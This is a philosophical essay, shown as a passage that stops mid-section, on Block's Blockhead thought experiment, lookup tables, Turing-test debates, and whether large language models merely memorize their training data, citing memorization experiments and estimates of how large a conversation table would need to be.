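# Blockhead, Lookup Tables and the Question of Whether Language Models Only Memorize

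## Lookup tables, language models and the charge of memorization

Blockhead is an imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous stored table. The philosopher Ned Block described it in 1981 to argue that intelligent-seeming behaviour does not prove intelligence, and other philosophers later named it. For about forty years it was mainly a topic in the philosophy of mind. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, then learned to converse fluently by training on a large part of the written internet. Some critics suspected that these programs were real versions of Blockhead, with memorized human text in place of the table. Others replied that no table of the required size could exist, so the programs had to be doing something else. Both sides rely on the idea of a lookup table, which can be explained with school arithmetic.

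### Tables, functions and methods

A lookup table is a stored list that pairs each input with its output. The multiplication table on a classroom wall, for example, has 144 entries, from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12. A child who wants 7 × 8 finds the row and column and reads off 56 without multiplying. The philosopher Yetman (2025) uses this example in *Representation in large language models* to show the characteristic weakness of lookup tables. They contain only the answers someone put into them, so a table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12.

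A child who has learned long multiplication can work out 13 × 12 or 4,817 × 96 with a procedure that fits on one page. On every question up to 12 × 12, this child and the child with the wall chart give identical answers, so they compute the same function over that range. A function is a pairing of inputs with outputs. The children differ in their algorithm, which is the series of steps they use to get from input to output.

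Testing the children on 13 × 12 would tell them apart, but only until someone adds a thirteenth row and column to the chart. As Yetman notes, a table can realize any finite function, however clever the method first used to compute it. A perfect score on a finite test therefore cannot by itself show whether a system calculates its answers or looks them up. The fact that a table could give the same answers also doesn't show that a system uses one. For any finite list of sums, a table could match the answers of a good accountant, who still gets them by adding.

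### What a language model is

A language model is a program that takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The pieces need not mean anything to a reader. For example, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", according to Millière and Buckner's two-part survey, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024).

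The program is a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple arithmetic operations. Its output for a given text depends on its parameters (or weights), the adjustable numbers in those operations. Millière and Buckner put the usual count between ten billion and a trillion. Training, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers. They start at random values, so the first predictions are no better than chance. The training program takes a passage from the training data, say "The cat is on the", and has the network assign probabilities to the next token. It compares these with the token that actually came next and shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this billions of times. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens of text. Developers usually add further training on sample conversations and human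 ratings, which turns a program that only continues text into one that answers questions.

After training, the parameters stay fixed. A user supplies a prompt, and the model produces probabilities for the next token. A separate rule then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the process. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take in at once, counting the prompt and the reply so far.

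A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a limited context window can receive only finitely many prompts. The number is enormous, but the trained model still computes a finite function, so some possible table matches it exactly, prompt by prompt. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), the law professor Mark Lemley and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper remark that one can rigorously relate a model's behaviour to a stochastic lookup table, meaning a table that answers with probabilities. They also insist that a model does not store information in the format of a table. A text file occupies a particular run of ones and zeros, but even the people who built a language model generally cannot point to the parameters that hold a particular document.

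The claim that a language model is just a lookup table can be true but uninformative if it only means that some table would match the model's outputs, since some table would match an accountant's outputs too. It is more interesting as a claim about how the model produces its outputs. Yetman finds this ambiguity in a well-known description by Emily Bender and colleagues, who wrote in 2021 that a language model works by "haphazardly stitching together" sequences of words from its training data. Hardly anyone would disagree if this describes the model's task, which is to continue text according to the statistics of a corpus. If it means that the model draws its replies from a memorized table, it is a substantive hypothesis that could be false.

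### The memorization explanation

The memorization explanation is a claim of this second, substantive kind. It holds that a language model succeeds because it stored the answers, or close copies of them, during training. Millière and Buckner compare such a model to a student who finds a test's answer key online and copies it. The student's score is real, but it isn't evidence of how well the student understands the subject.

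Training data on the scale of the internet often includes the answers to the tests used to evaluate a model. Researchers call this data contamination, and it has distorted published results. In the second part of their survey, Millière and Buckner cite evidence that GPT-4's training data contained solutions to problems from the programming contest Codeforces. The model did much worse on contest problems that were not in the data than its reported scores suggested.

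Neural networks can also memorize on this scale, as researchers showed with image classifiers years before the current chatbots. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took CIFAR10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks, and replaced the training labels with random ones. One frog might now be labeled "truck" and the next "deer". No rule connects such labels to the pictures, so a network can get them all right only by memorizing each picture's label. The networks did this with the same training settings as before and only a modest increase in training time. The table gives results for three of them, trained without the usual techniques for discouraging memorization. Test accuracy is measured on pictures held back from training, where guessing scores 10%.

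| Network | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| AlexNet | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Three-layer perceptron | 100% | 10.48% | 52.39% |

On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network learned to reproduce 95.20% of about a million labels assigned at random from a thousand categories. A perfect score on the training data therefore does not show that a network has found a rule.

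But the last column of the table is just as important. With true labels, the same small Inception network correctly classified 85.75% of the held-back pictures, although it had no stored label for any of them. It had the capacity to memorize all its training data, yet it still generalized, meaning it performed correctly on inputs outside that data. A network can also do both at once. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks memorized the false ones and still learned whatever pattern remained in the true ones.

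It is still unexplained why training yields mere storage in one case and generalization in the other. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn 2026) reviews the attempts to explain it. The classical theory guarantees that, given enough training data, a model will very probably perform about the same on new data as on its training data, if the learning method chooses from a sufficiently restricted class of candidate models. A network that can fit random labels is not choosing from such a class, so the guarantee does not apply. Newer accounts hold that training favours the simplest of the many solutions that fit the data perfectly, but no theorem links that sort of simplicity to success on new cases. Researchers therefore cannot tell in advance from the theory whether a particular language model has reached a particular answer by memorization, and have to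 examine the case itself.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested whether 14 models had memorized long stretches of text from 200 books. They moved a window of 100 tokens through each book, gave the model the first 50 tokens as a prompt, and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorized if that probability reached one in a thousand. This threshold is strict, because to reach it, a model must give the correct token a probability of about 87% on average across all 50 tokens. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was an exception for a few titles. Prompted with the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it produced nearly the whole book, 304 pages, and Lemley and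 Cooper report a 99.2% match with the original. Many of the differences were in formatting or American spelling.

Storage seems to be the only explanation. Cooper and colleagues, following earlier work, say the text has to be encoded in the parameters because there is nowhere else it could be. But the same procedure failed on *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey that was also in the training data. The model wrote a plausible, similar story in new sentences, though it gave the hero's correct name, which was not in the prompt. This failure does not prove that the model holds no copy of the novel, since another prompt might have worked. Still, Lemley and Cooper conclude that neither "models memorize" nor "models don't memorize" is correct as a general statement.

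The books show that retrieval happens when a prompt matches the start of a stored text. They are much weaker evidence about how a model answers a question that nobody has asked before. The memorization explanation can cover that case only through its clause about close copies, and much of the later argument depends on how close a copy must be.

### Blockhead as a null hypothesis

Millière and Buckner propose starting from the claim that language models are mere Blockheads and trying to refute it. They would treat the claim as a null hypothesis, which in statistics is the assumption that researchers hold until the data rule it out. A drug trial, for example, begins by assuming that the drug does nothing. Millière and Buckner's precedent is Morgan's canon, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan's rule that nobody should explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one will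 do. A researcher who sees an animal do something clever therefore first tries to explain it by reflexes or simple conditioning. For a language model, the first explanation to try would be memory lookup.

They say from the start that they do not expect the null hypothesis to survive. The hypothesis sets a standard for evidence, which a high score on a public exam does not meet because a machine with the answer key would get the same score.

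Putting lookup at the bottom of the scale is odd, however. A reflex needs little machinery and little memory. Lookup is also simple to carry out, since the machine only has to match an input and read off an entry, but for open-ended conversation it needs an enormous amount of storage. The Blockhead hypothesis therefore faces an objection that nobody would raise against a reflex, which is that the table would be too large to fit in the machine.

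By 2026, Millière and Buckner had given up the literal version of the memorization charge. In *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), they write that language models are "not Blockheads in a literal sense", because they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data and because their capacity for memorization is limited. Novelty alone proves little, since a program that strings words together at random also writes sentences nobody has seen. The limit on memorization is the stronger reason because it bears on good answers as well as new ones. It does not rule out a subtler suspicion, which they also discuss, that a model handles a new question by its similarity to memorized examples. In the conclusion to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, they did not think philosophical argument alone could settle the question, and they called for experiments on what happens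 inside the models.

### A table that is possible and cannot exist

Two arguments in this debate use lookup tables, and they rely on different assumptions. Block argued that if a table could in principle sustain any conversation, then a test that examines only the conversation cannot certify intelligence. This requires the table to be logically possible, even if nobody could build it. People who reject the memorization explanation need the table to be physically impossible.

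These claims are compatible, as multiplication again shows. The whole numbers of up to fifty digits form about 10<sup>100</sup> pairs, while the observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. A table of all those products is a coherent idea, but nobody will ever make one. A phone program that correctly multiplies any two of these numbers is therefore not reading the answers from a complete table. The counting argument about language models follows the same reasoning, but it needs more premises because conversations rarely have one right answer and models are sometimes wrong.

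Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020, in a paper that Yetman discusses, that a language model would have to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs to reply coherently to unfamiliar inputs. At the time, the size of the table this would require looked like a reason to expect language models to fail. They now reply coherently to a great many unfamiliar inputs, so anyone who still accepts Bender and Koller's premise has to conclude that the models don't rely on memorized pairs to do so.

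## Block's conversation machine and the argument against behavioural tests

Block designed his machine to refute a definition of intelligence that philosophers and computer scientists had drawn from the mathematician Alan Turing. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a question about a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. The computer may mislead the judge in any way it can, for example by waiting a while and then giving a plausible wrong answer when asked to multiply two large numbers. It does well if judges misidentify the players about as often as they do when the players are a man and a woman and the man pretends to be a woman. Later writers named this game the Turing test.

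### The definition Block attacked

Many readers took the Turing test as a definition, under which being intelligent means passing the test. *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the 1981 paper in which Block describes the machine in full, first repairs this definition so that his objection applies to the best available version.

The judge was the weak part of the test, because people are easy to fool. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program, ELIZA, that imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to keywords. A user who typed "My father is afraid of everybody" would get one of its stock responses to the word "father". Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program privately. Judges might also reject an intelligent machine for its machinelike style. Block therefore replaced the judge with an assumption that somebody could say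 what makes a series of replies "sensible" without relying on the idea of intelligence. He doubted that anyone could do this but granted it for the sake of argument.

Block also had to allow for people who could talk sensibly but don't, because they are paralysed or have a reason to play dumb. His revised definition therefore requires only the capacity to do so. He called it the neo-Turing Test conception of intelligence, which holds that intelligence, or at any rate conversational intelligence, is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of verbal inputs. A system must be able to handle everything the judge might have typed, as well as what the judge did type. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else.

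This is a form of behaviourism, the view that having a mental state is only a matter of how one behaves or would behave. By 1981 behaviourism about states such as pain had lost much of its credibility, partly because the philosopher Hilary Putnam had argued that people with extreme self-control could be in pain without any tendency to show it, and that a perfect actor could show every sign of pain while feeling none. The same argument doesn't seem to work for intelligence. A clever person who feigns stupidity is still able to reply sensibly, and it is hard to see how anyone could feign intelligence perfectly without being intelligent. Block offered his machine as an example of how this could happen, because it would behave just as an intelligent person does but have no mind.

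### Strings, trees and Aunt Bertha

Block starts with what he calls typable strings, which are sequences of sentences that a human typist could type in an hour or less. There are finitely many, because a typist can type only so many letters in an hour. Most are rubbish, but some read as conversations in which at least one party always makes a reasonable contribution, and Block calls these sensible strings. The standard is loose enough that a nonsensical second sentence counts as sensible if the judge opens with "Let's see you talk nonsense".

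A very large, clever and well-funded team could in principle list all the sensible strings. To keep the replies convincing, the team would probably have to imitate one specific personality. Block suggests his Aunt Bertha, answering silly questions at a teletype.

The string-searcher version of the machine keeps the finished list on tape. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence, B. The judge types C. The machine then finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one at random and types its fourth sentence. It continues like this until the hour is up.

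Block also describes a tree-searcher, which avoids storing the same opening more than once. The programmers write a single reply to each sentence the judge might type first, then a single reply to each sentence the judge might type after that, and so on down the tree. The computer scientist Drew McDermott draws part of such a tree in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), a critique of Block's argument. If the judge opens with "It's so sunny today", the machine follows the branch for that message and prints the stored reply, "Gee, the forecast was for rain". The tree then divides again for each message the judge might send next. If the judge types "Yes, I lied", the machine prints "I guess I pass the first part of the test!" If the judge had opened with "Looks like rain", the machine would have taken a different branch and printed "My garden can use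 it!"

The last reply in the sunny conversation sounds like someone who has noticed a trick and is pleased about it, but the machine only compared a message with the labels below its current position and printed the text stored there.

The machine can seem to remember things in the same way. In another of McDermott's examples, a judge says "My name is Pradeep" and warns that a question about the name will come later. The machine has nowhere to store the name, but it answers correctly because everything below "My name is Pradeep" is a separate part of the tree, where the programmers have already put "Pradeep" into the replies. A nearly identical part, with a different name in it, sits below "My name is Michio". The table also has to reproduce hesitation. Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so McDermott has the table store a time for printing each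 character of each reply.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, described a simpler version of the idea in the 1956 volume *Automata Studies*, 25 years before Block published. They imagined a machine with a complete set of arbitrarily chosen responses to all possible inputs, which "merely looks up in a 'dictionary' the appropriate response". The philosopher Jack Copeland quotes the passage in his introduction to Turing's paper. The machine would satisfy what Shannon and McCarthy took to be Turing's definition of thinking, yet nobody would ordinarily say that it thinks. They concluded, as McDermott notes, that a definition of thinking must include something about how a machine arrives at its responses, a remark that Block developed into a full argument.

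### From the machine to psychologism

The argument has five steps.

1. If the neo-Turing Test conception is correct, then anything that can reply sensibly to whatever a judge types is intelligent, in every logically possible case.
2. The string-searcher is logically possible, and it can reply sensibly to whatever a judge types.
3. The string-searcher is not intelligent.
4. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and the conception is false.
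5. Since a system can have all the right behaviour, actual and potential, and still lack intelligence, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

Block calls this last claim psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the character of the internal information processing that produces it. Two systems could behave identically in every actual or possible situation, yet one could be fully intelligent while the other was not intelligent at all.

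The first step of the argument covers every logically possible case because the neo-Turing Test conception is a claim about what intelligence is. Block could not see what kind of experiment would support it as an empirical hypothesis. A single conceivable exception refutes a claim about what something is, so Block could dismiss the objection that his table would be impossibly large.

Block points out a small gap in his argument for psychologism. A machine that always says something sensible may not say what any particular person would say, so he has not quite produced two systems with identical behaviour. To close the gap, he supposes that the programmers use a psychological or physiological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say. The table then gives the same replies as a real person, but Block thinks this makes the machine no more intelligent.

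Psychologism is also a modest claim. It requires only that at least one kind of processing cannot produce intelligent behaviour. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films. Psychologists on both planets then discover that Martian minds work on quite different principles from human ones. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent, and psychologism doesn't require that conclusion. So on Block's view, the fact that a language model works differently from a brain doesn't count against its intelligence, but evidence that it works like the string-searcher would.

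### Echoes, accidents and where the table came from

The argument so far depends on the claim that the machine is not intelligent, which most people find obvious. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and gives two explanations for why, which lead to different conclusions about other machines.

One explanation is that the machine only echoes its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, a programmer has already thought of that pun as a reply to that conversation, and colleagues might credit the programmer with the wit. A machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would produce replies that none of its makers had thought of, and Block would credit the machine with those. The argument therefore doesn't apply to every machine, even though people program them all.

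Block supports the echo explanation with a story about chess, which the philosopher Georges Rey told him was true. A player takes on two grandmasters at once, playing black against one and white against the other. He waits for the first grandmaster's move and plays it against the second, then plays the second's reply against the first. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so the player is sure to beat one of them or draw with both. He needs no talent for chess, and in Block's telling he got the method from a comic book. An observer who saw only the moves would take him for a genius. Block concludes that our ordinary concept of intelligence allows for a performance to mislead us when it echoes somebody else's.

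In a footnote, however, Block warns readers not to conclude that echoing makes the machine unintelligent. If a cosmic accident had produced the same tape, with no team and no Aunt Bertha, the machine would have nobody to echo and would be just as stupid. It is unintelligent because its information processing is "of the most elementary sort". The echoes explain only why it looks intelligent.

This correction matters for language models, which learned to write from human text. If echoing were the fault, that origin would count heavily against them, whatever their internal processing. According to the footnote, the origin of the material matters much less than what a system does with it. But Block says little about how much processing would be enough. He says the machine lacks a certain "richness", which perhaps involves applying abstract principles of problem solving and learning, and that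 he wishes he could say more. In his defence, he points out that one can refute a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive without having a better definition. That is a fair reply for a clear case like the string-searcher, but it doesn't help us judge a system that does more than match strings and less than a person does.

In *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, asks where a giant lookup table, or GLUT, could have come from. He is writing about consciousness, which Block's argument leaves aside, and his example is a human body controlled by a lookup table instead of a brain. The body talks about its inner life and writes philosophy papers on consciousness. Nearly all possible tables of that size would produce gibberish, so Yudkowsky argues that anyone who imagines one that talks like a person must explain how it was selected.

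The obvious explanation is that someone computed the table from a full description of a human brain. The table's talk about consciousness then comes from a conscious process, just as the words coming out of a cellphone, which is not conscious, come from the person at the other end. A philosopher might answer that the table came out of a huge bin of random tables. In that case something had to pick the right one, and Yudkowsky traces the talk about consciousness to whatever picked it. If the philosopher insists that the draw was pure luck, Yudkowsky grants that the table would not be conscious, so he and Block agree about that case.

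Yudkowsky's question explains why a good conversation is normally evidence of a mind somewhere, even when the thing producing it has none. He applies the point to a chatbot that remixes what people have written about consciousness. Its output sounds as it does because those people were conscious, whether or not the chatbot is conscious too.

### Does the machine's own talk give it away?

Block's argument also depends on the machine's behaviour being as good as an intelligent being's. The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami rejects this assumption in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005). He agrees that the machine has no intelligence, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. If he is right, the example supports a version of behaviourism. He sides with Wittgenstein that, as far as psychology is concerned, "there may be chaos inside".

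An observer could notice differences between the machine's talk and a person's. For example, the machine has no information about anything that happened after the team finished recording, so a question about this week's news would expose it. Block replies that intelligence doesn't require knowledge of current events. The team could give the machine the personality of a Robinson Crusoe who has been cut off for 25 years.

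The tree-searcher also has the same conversation with every judge who types the same things. McDermott points out that the trick works only if the judges can't compare notes. But he adds that any physical system would repeat itself if someone could reset it to exactly the same state after each interview. People seem different only because nobody can reset them this way.

A more serious difference is that the machine can converse only for a length of time its makers fix in advance. Block answers that people have limits too, since few could pass a test that lasted ninety years and nobody could pass one that lasted five hundred. He also sketches variants that would last longer. The programmers could keep adding to the strings during the test, without seeing what the judge types. Or, if human memory held only two hundred years of conversation, the strings could be loops a thousand years long,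 and no human judge would notice when they started again.

A critic can object that people could continue a conversation forever if it weren't for death, boredom and limited memory, much as linguists claim that a speaker can in principle understand sentences of any length. The string-searcher has no such unlimited ability, even in principle. Block concedes this, but to state the difference, the critic has to separate a person's language mechanisms from memory and motivation and say what the language mechanisms would do if memory and motivation didn't interfere. That is a theory about what goes on inside people, so a behaviourist can't use it.

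The machine also only talks. Someone who says that the kettle is boiling will usually take it off the heat, but the machine's words have no connection with anything it does. If this is Ben-Yami's complaint, the best answer is Block's extension of the machine to a robot. An intelligent being could have senses with limited resolution. Martian eyes, for instance, might send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Only finitely many such pictures can arrive in a finite time, and the same is true of the other senses and of movements. A table could therefore pair every possible history of stimulation with a movement, and a robot with such a table would have every behavioural capacity that people have. McDermott, who sticks to typed conversation, shows how far-fetched this is, since the table would need entries for every way in which the robot's surroundings could develop, including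 a jet passing overhead or an opponent's shots at ping-pong. But Block's argument requires only that the robot be conceivable.

The robot is a serious problem for Ben-Yami's position. For any finite stretch of behaviour that an intelligent being could show, some table would produce it, so the table cannot be lacking a finite pattern of behaviour. A behaviourist can still refuse to call the robot unintelligent, but must then give up the judgement about the machine that Ben-Yami shares with Block.

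### A table made from a mind

McDermott thinks this judgement came too easily. One of his ground rules excludes a table whose replies were written by a team of people. His argument starts with an actor who sits in the next room and answers the judge live as Aunt Bertha, which everyone would call cheating. If a separate actor instead recorded a reply to each message the judge might send next, and the matching reply were played back, the judge would still be talking to actors, with a short delay. The actors could work two messages ahead, then three, and finally the whole hour ahead. McDermott sees no point along the way at which the judge stops talking to them, so he disqualifies any table made like this.

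He then offers another way to make one. Most cognitive scientists work on the assumption that a computer program could in principle model a human mind, at least leaving aside conscious experience. McDermott asks only that this not be ruled out. Suppose, then, that a program models Aunt Bertha and is as intelligent as she is. It runs in a loop, in which it reads a message, works out a reaction from its stored knowledge, updates that knowledge, replies and waits for the next message.

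Programmers routinely use optimizing compilers, which rewrite programs to run faster without changing what they do. For instance, a compiler can replace an instruction to repeat a step three times with three copies of the step. An hour has room for a limited number of messages, so Aunt Bertha's whole loop could be unrolled in the same way. A program could also calculate her reaction to every message the judge could send in advance and keep only the results. McDermott proves that a series of such changes, each of which preserves the program's behaviour, turns the original program into a set of "if" statements equivalent to Block's table. The changes are automatic, so nobody has to think up the replies. He then asks at which step the program stopped being intelligent. Its abilities never changed, and he finds no plausible place to draw the line, so one should grant the table whatever mental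 states one grants the original program.

McDermott thinks the table strikes nearly everyone as stupid because they have a misleading picture of it. People imagine someone who looks things up, like a person who can find square roots only in a printed list, and they notice how little that person understands. But the machine contains no such person, and ordinary computers look up their own instructions in tables all the time. The tree shape doesn't prove anything either. Any digital computer that runs for an hour can pass through only finitely many states, so one could draw the possible conversations of even the cleverest program as a tree. What counts is how the machine gets from one point in the tree to the next. Here McDermott is much closer to Block than he makes it sound, because psychologism is the view that a difference in how a machine works could matter even if its behaviour stays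 the same.

McDermott's question about the missing line has a well-known weakness. A man who loses his hair one strand at a time ends up bald, even though no single loss makes him bald. Likewise, the first program and the final table could differ even though the change between them was gradual.

The table and a program that models Aunt Bertha do seem to differ in how their earlier states affect later ones. The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, whose textbook McDermott quotes, say that the state behind the table machine's early replies "plays the wrong kind of role" in causing the state behind its later ones. For example, when the modelled Aunt Bertha learns that the judge is called Pradeep, the program changes a record that affects every later reply in which the name matters. If an engineer altered that record, all those replies would change together. In the table, each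 reply is stored separately, so the engineer could change the name in one to "Fred" and every other reply would still contain "Pradeep". Nothing in the table does the job of a single belief. McDermott answers that the roles differ in detail and not in kind, since a belief in the table is spread over all the positions at which the machine would act on it. But it is strange to call a collection of separate entries that happen to agree a belief, because their agreement was fixed when the table was made and nothing in the running machine maintains it.

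The multiplication chart on the classroom wall raises the same doubt more simply. Reading an answer off the chart is not multiplying, even if a child who can multiply worked out every entry. If Aunt Bertha's program did any thinking, it did so while filling in the table. Block considered this kind of case when he let his programmers derive her replies from a theory of her psychology, and he said that it changed nothing essential.

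These replies make a good case that McDermott's table does not think. They don't fully refute his conclusion, which is only that nobody may dismiss the table's intelligence without giving reasons. Anyone who gives reasons has to say that thinking requires states that affect one another in certain ways, and Block's main text offers no such account. He comes closest in another footnote, where he suggests that a different imaginary device is unintelligent because the causal relations among its states don't mirror those among our mental states. This standard is much more informative than "richness", and researchers can try to apply it to a real machine by examining its internal workings.

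### What Turing needed

Copeland and Proudfoot (2009) argue in *Turing's test* that Block's machine doesn't undermine Turing's position, because Turing called success in the game a criterion for thinking and never offered a definition. They don't defend the machine's intelligence. In a BBC radio discussion in 1952, Turing said that he didn't want to define thinking, and that if he had to, he could probably say only that it was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head". His 1950 paper also allows that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would lose the game, which would be impossible if thinking were defined as success in the game.

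A definition has to hold in all possible worlds. As Copeland notes, if "bachelor" means an unmarried man of marriageable age, then no bachelor anywhere, real or imaginary, is married. Block's table is therefore a good objection to defining thinking as success in the imitation game, but it does little against the claim that whatever in fact does well in the game also thinks. A smoke alarm is a good test for fire, even though one can imagine a world full of harmless smoke. According to Copeland and Proudfoot, Turing needed his test to be reliable only in the actual world, where nobody could store or search the table.

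There is some evidence that Turing would have answered this way. In the same broadcast, the mathematician Max Newman said that one could write a routine in only an hour or two that found the best chess move by analysing every possible continuation, but that it would take thousands of millions of years to produce the result. Turing replied that this question of time involved "all the real technical difficulty". Following Copeland, Proudfoot uses the discussion in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* to reply to Block that we could not build a machine that imitated people from a table, and that if we could, it would take years to answer each question.

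This correction looks right as history, although Block did not give up his reading. His later chapter *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* still introduces the Turing test as an influential attempt to define "intelligence". His argument survives the correction because he aimed it at the neo-Turing Test conception, which he wrote himself and which is a claim about what intelligence is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* also connects Blockhead with the claim that certain behaviour is logically sufficient for having a mind. The machine can't show that a good conversation is no evidence of intelligence.

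Block has a weak answer for those who care only about the actual world. He says that, as far as anyone knows, physics allows infinitely divisible matter, in which the whole tape might fit into a space the size of a human head. This shows at most that nobody has proved the table impossible. It gives no reason to suspect that any machine we actually talk to contains one.

The philosopher James Moor, whose view Proudfoot discusses, treats the Turing test as a way of gathering evidence. If a machine passes a rigorous version, we have good grounds to infer that it is intelligent, though we can withdraw the inference if we learn something new about the machine. Proudfoot objects that this isn't what Turing meant. In a 1948 report, Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept", one that depends partly on the observer, and remarked that we are less tempted to see intelligence in a thing once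 we can explain and predict what it does. Whatever Turing meant, Moor's version is the useful one for judging a real machine. Under it, the size of the lookup table matters, as it never did for Block, because a table too big to fit inside a machine cannot produce the machine's good replies.

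## How large a complete table of conversations would be

In Part V of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637, available in English on IntraText), René Descartes argued that a machine built to look and act like a person could not hold enough replies to pass for one. He could imagine a machine that asks what you want when touched in one place and cries out that it is hurt when touched in another. But he thought no machine could arrange words in enough different ways to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can.

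Descartes argues that reason is a "universal instrument", useful on every occasion, while a machine's organs "need a particular arrangement for each particular action". A machine that could cope with everything that happens in life would therefore need more arrangements than anyone could build into it. He calls such a machine "morally impossible", an old phrase for something that involves no contradiction but can be ignored in practice.

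A machine with one arrangement for each occasion is a lookup table made of moving parts. Descartes didn't estimate how many parts it would need. He also assumed that machines can't work any other way, but a pocket calculator uses one arrangement to multiply any two numbers that fit on its display. So his argument applies only to machines that have a separate part for each occasion, and its strength depends on how many occasions there are.

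### Block's estimate and his replies

In 1981, Block estimated the number of possible conversations as an objection to his own machine. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that English has about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical sentences of twenty words. Block assumed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10<sup>15</sup> of them also make sense, and he supposed that an hour's test takes 100 sentences. If any sentence can follow any other, the number of possible strings is 10<sup>15</sup> to the 100th power, or 10<sup>1500</sup>, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

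This guess is too high in one respect, since most sequences of meaningful sentences are not sensible conversations. But the judge may type anything, and McDermott got a much larger number by counting what a judge could type. He limited each message to 500 characters and mostly to the 10,000 most common words, allowing a few invented names and some punctuation. That still leaves more than 10<sup>367</sup> possible opening messages, and the machine needs a reply to each. For fifty exchanges, he estimates that the tree has about 10<sup>17,500</sup> positions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 10<sup>22,278</sup>, from a 2014 version of his paper. These estimates differ by thousands of orders of magnitude, but all far exceed the number of things available to build a table from.

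Block's argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, but he also tried to show that some version might be physically possible, and he suggested several ways to save space.

One way to shrink the table was to replace the list of strings with the tree-searcher. The judge types only 50 of the 100 sentences, and the tree needs just one reply to each, so on Block's figures it has about 10<sup>750</sup> branches, compared with 10<sup>1500</sup> strings in the list. Another was to hold the test in Basic English, a simplified version of the language with 850 words. Even on the very generous assumption that this leaves only a million meaningful sentences of twenty words, fifty of them in a row can occur in 10<sup>300</sup> ways.

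Block also pointed out that his machine performs better than it has to. People misread questions, lose interest and ramble, and some would spend the hour complaining about the test. A machine that only had to do as well as most people could perhaps use a smaller set of trees and some tricks like ELIZA's.

McDermott objects that the tricks useful for shrinking the table would turn it into a different kind of machine. A programmer could avoid storing a separate part of the tree for Pradeep, Michio and every other name by adding a register, a storage location that holds whatever name the judge types. This would compress the table, but the machine would then record a fact and use it later, which the pure table never does. Anyone who added enough such devices to make the machine fit in a building and still pass the test would have done the artificial intelligence research that the table was supposed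 to make unnecessary. The common judgement that the pure table is stupid doesn't apply to a small program with many clever devices in it.

Block conceded that tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion, in which the possibilities multiply with every turn, because "the whole point of the machine is to substitute memory for intelligence". At some length of conversation, any such machine would become too big to exist, but he hoped this length might be greater than any needed to imitate human conversation.

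### How many conversations are likely

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber worked out how long a conversation the largest possible table could cover, rather than how large a table an hour's conversation would need. This limit is the critical test length, beyond which no physically possible table could hold all the replies.

This required a less arbitrary count of inputs than Block's, which he took from Claude Shannon's work on the entropy of English. Entropy measures how hard a text is to predict, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Shannon had people read part of a passage and guess the next character. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) explains that an alphabet of 26 letters and a space could carry about 4.8 bits per character if the characters came in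 random order. But people guess the next character of real English much better than they could if the order were random, and Shannon's results put its entropy at about one bit per character.

Entropy gives the number of texts that are at all likely to occur. A hundred coin tosses can come out in 2<sup>100</sup> ways, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. If each character of English is about as uncertain as a coin toss, there are also roughly 2<sup>100</sup> likely texts of a hundred characters. There are about 10<sup>143</sup> possible strings of a hundred letters and spaces, but nearly all are gibberish that a judge would hardly ever type.

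Shieber assumes five characters per word, which gives about five bits per word at roughly one bit per character. Miller's estimate of 10<sup>30</sup> twenty-word sentences implies the same rate, since it works out to about 100 bits per sentence. Block arbitrarily cuts the number of sentences to 10<sup>15</sup>, which halves the rate to two and a half bits per word.

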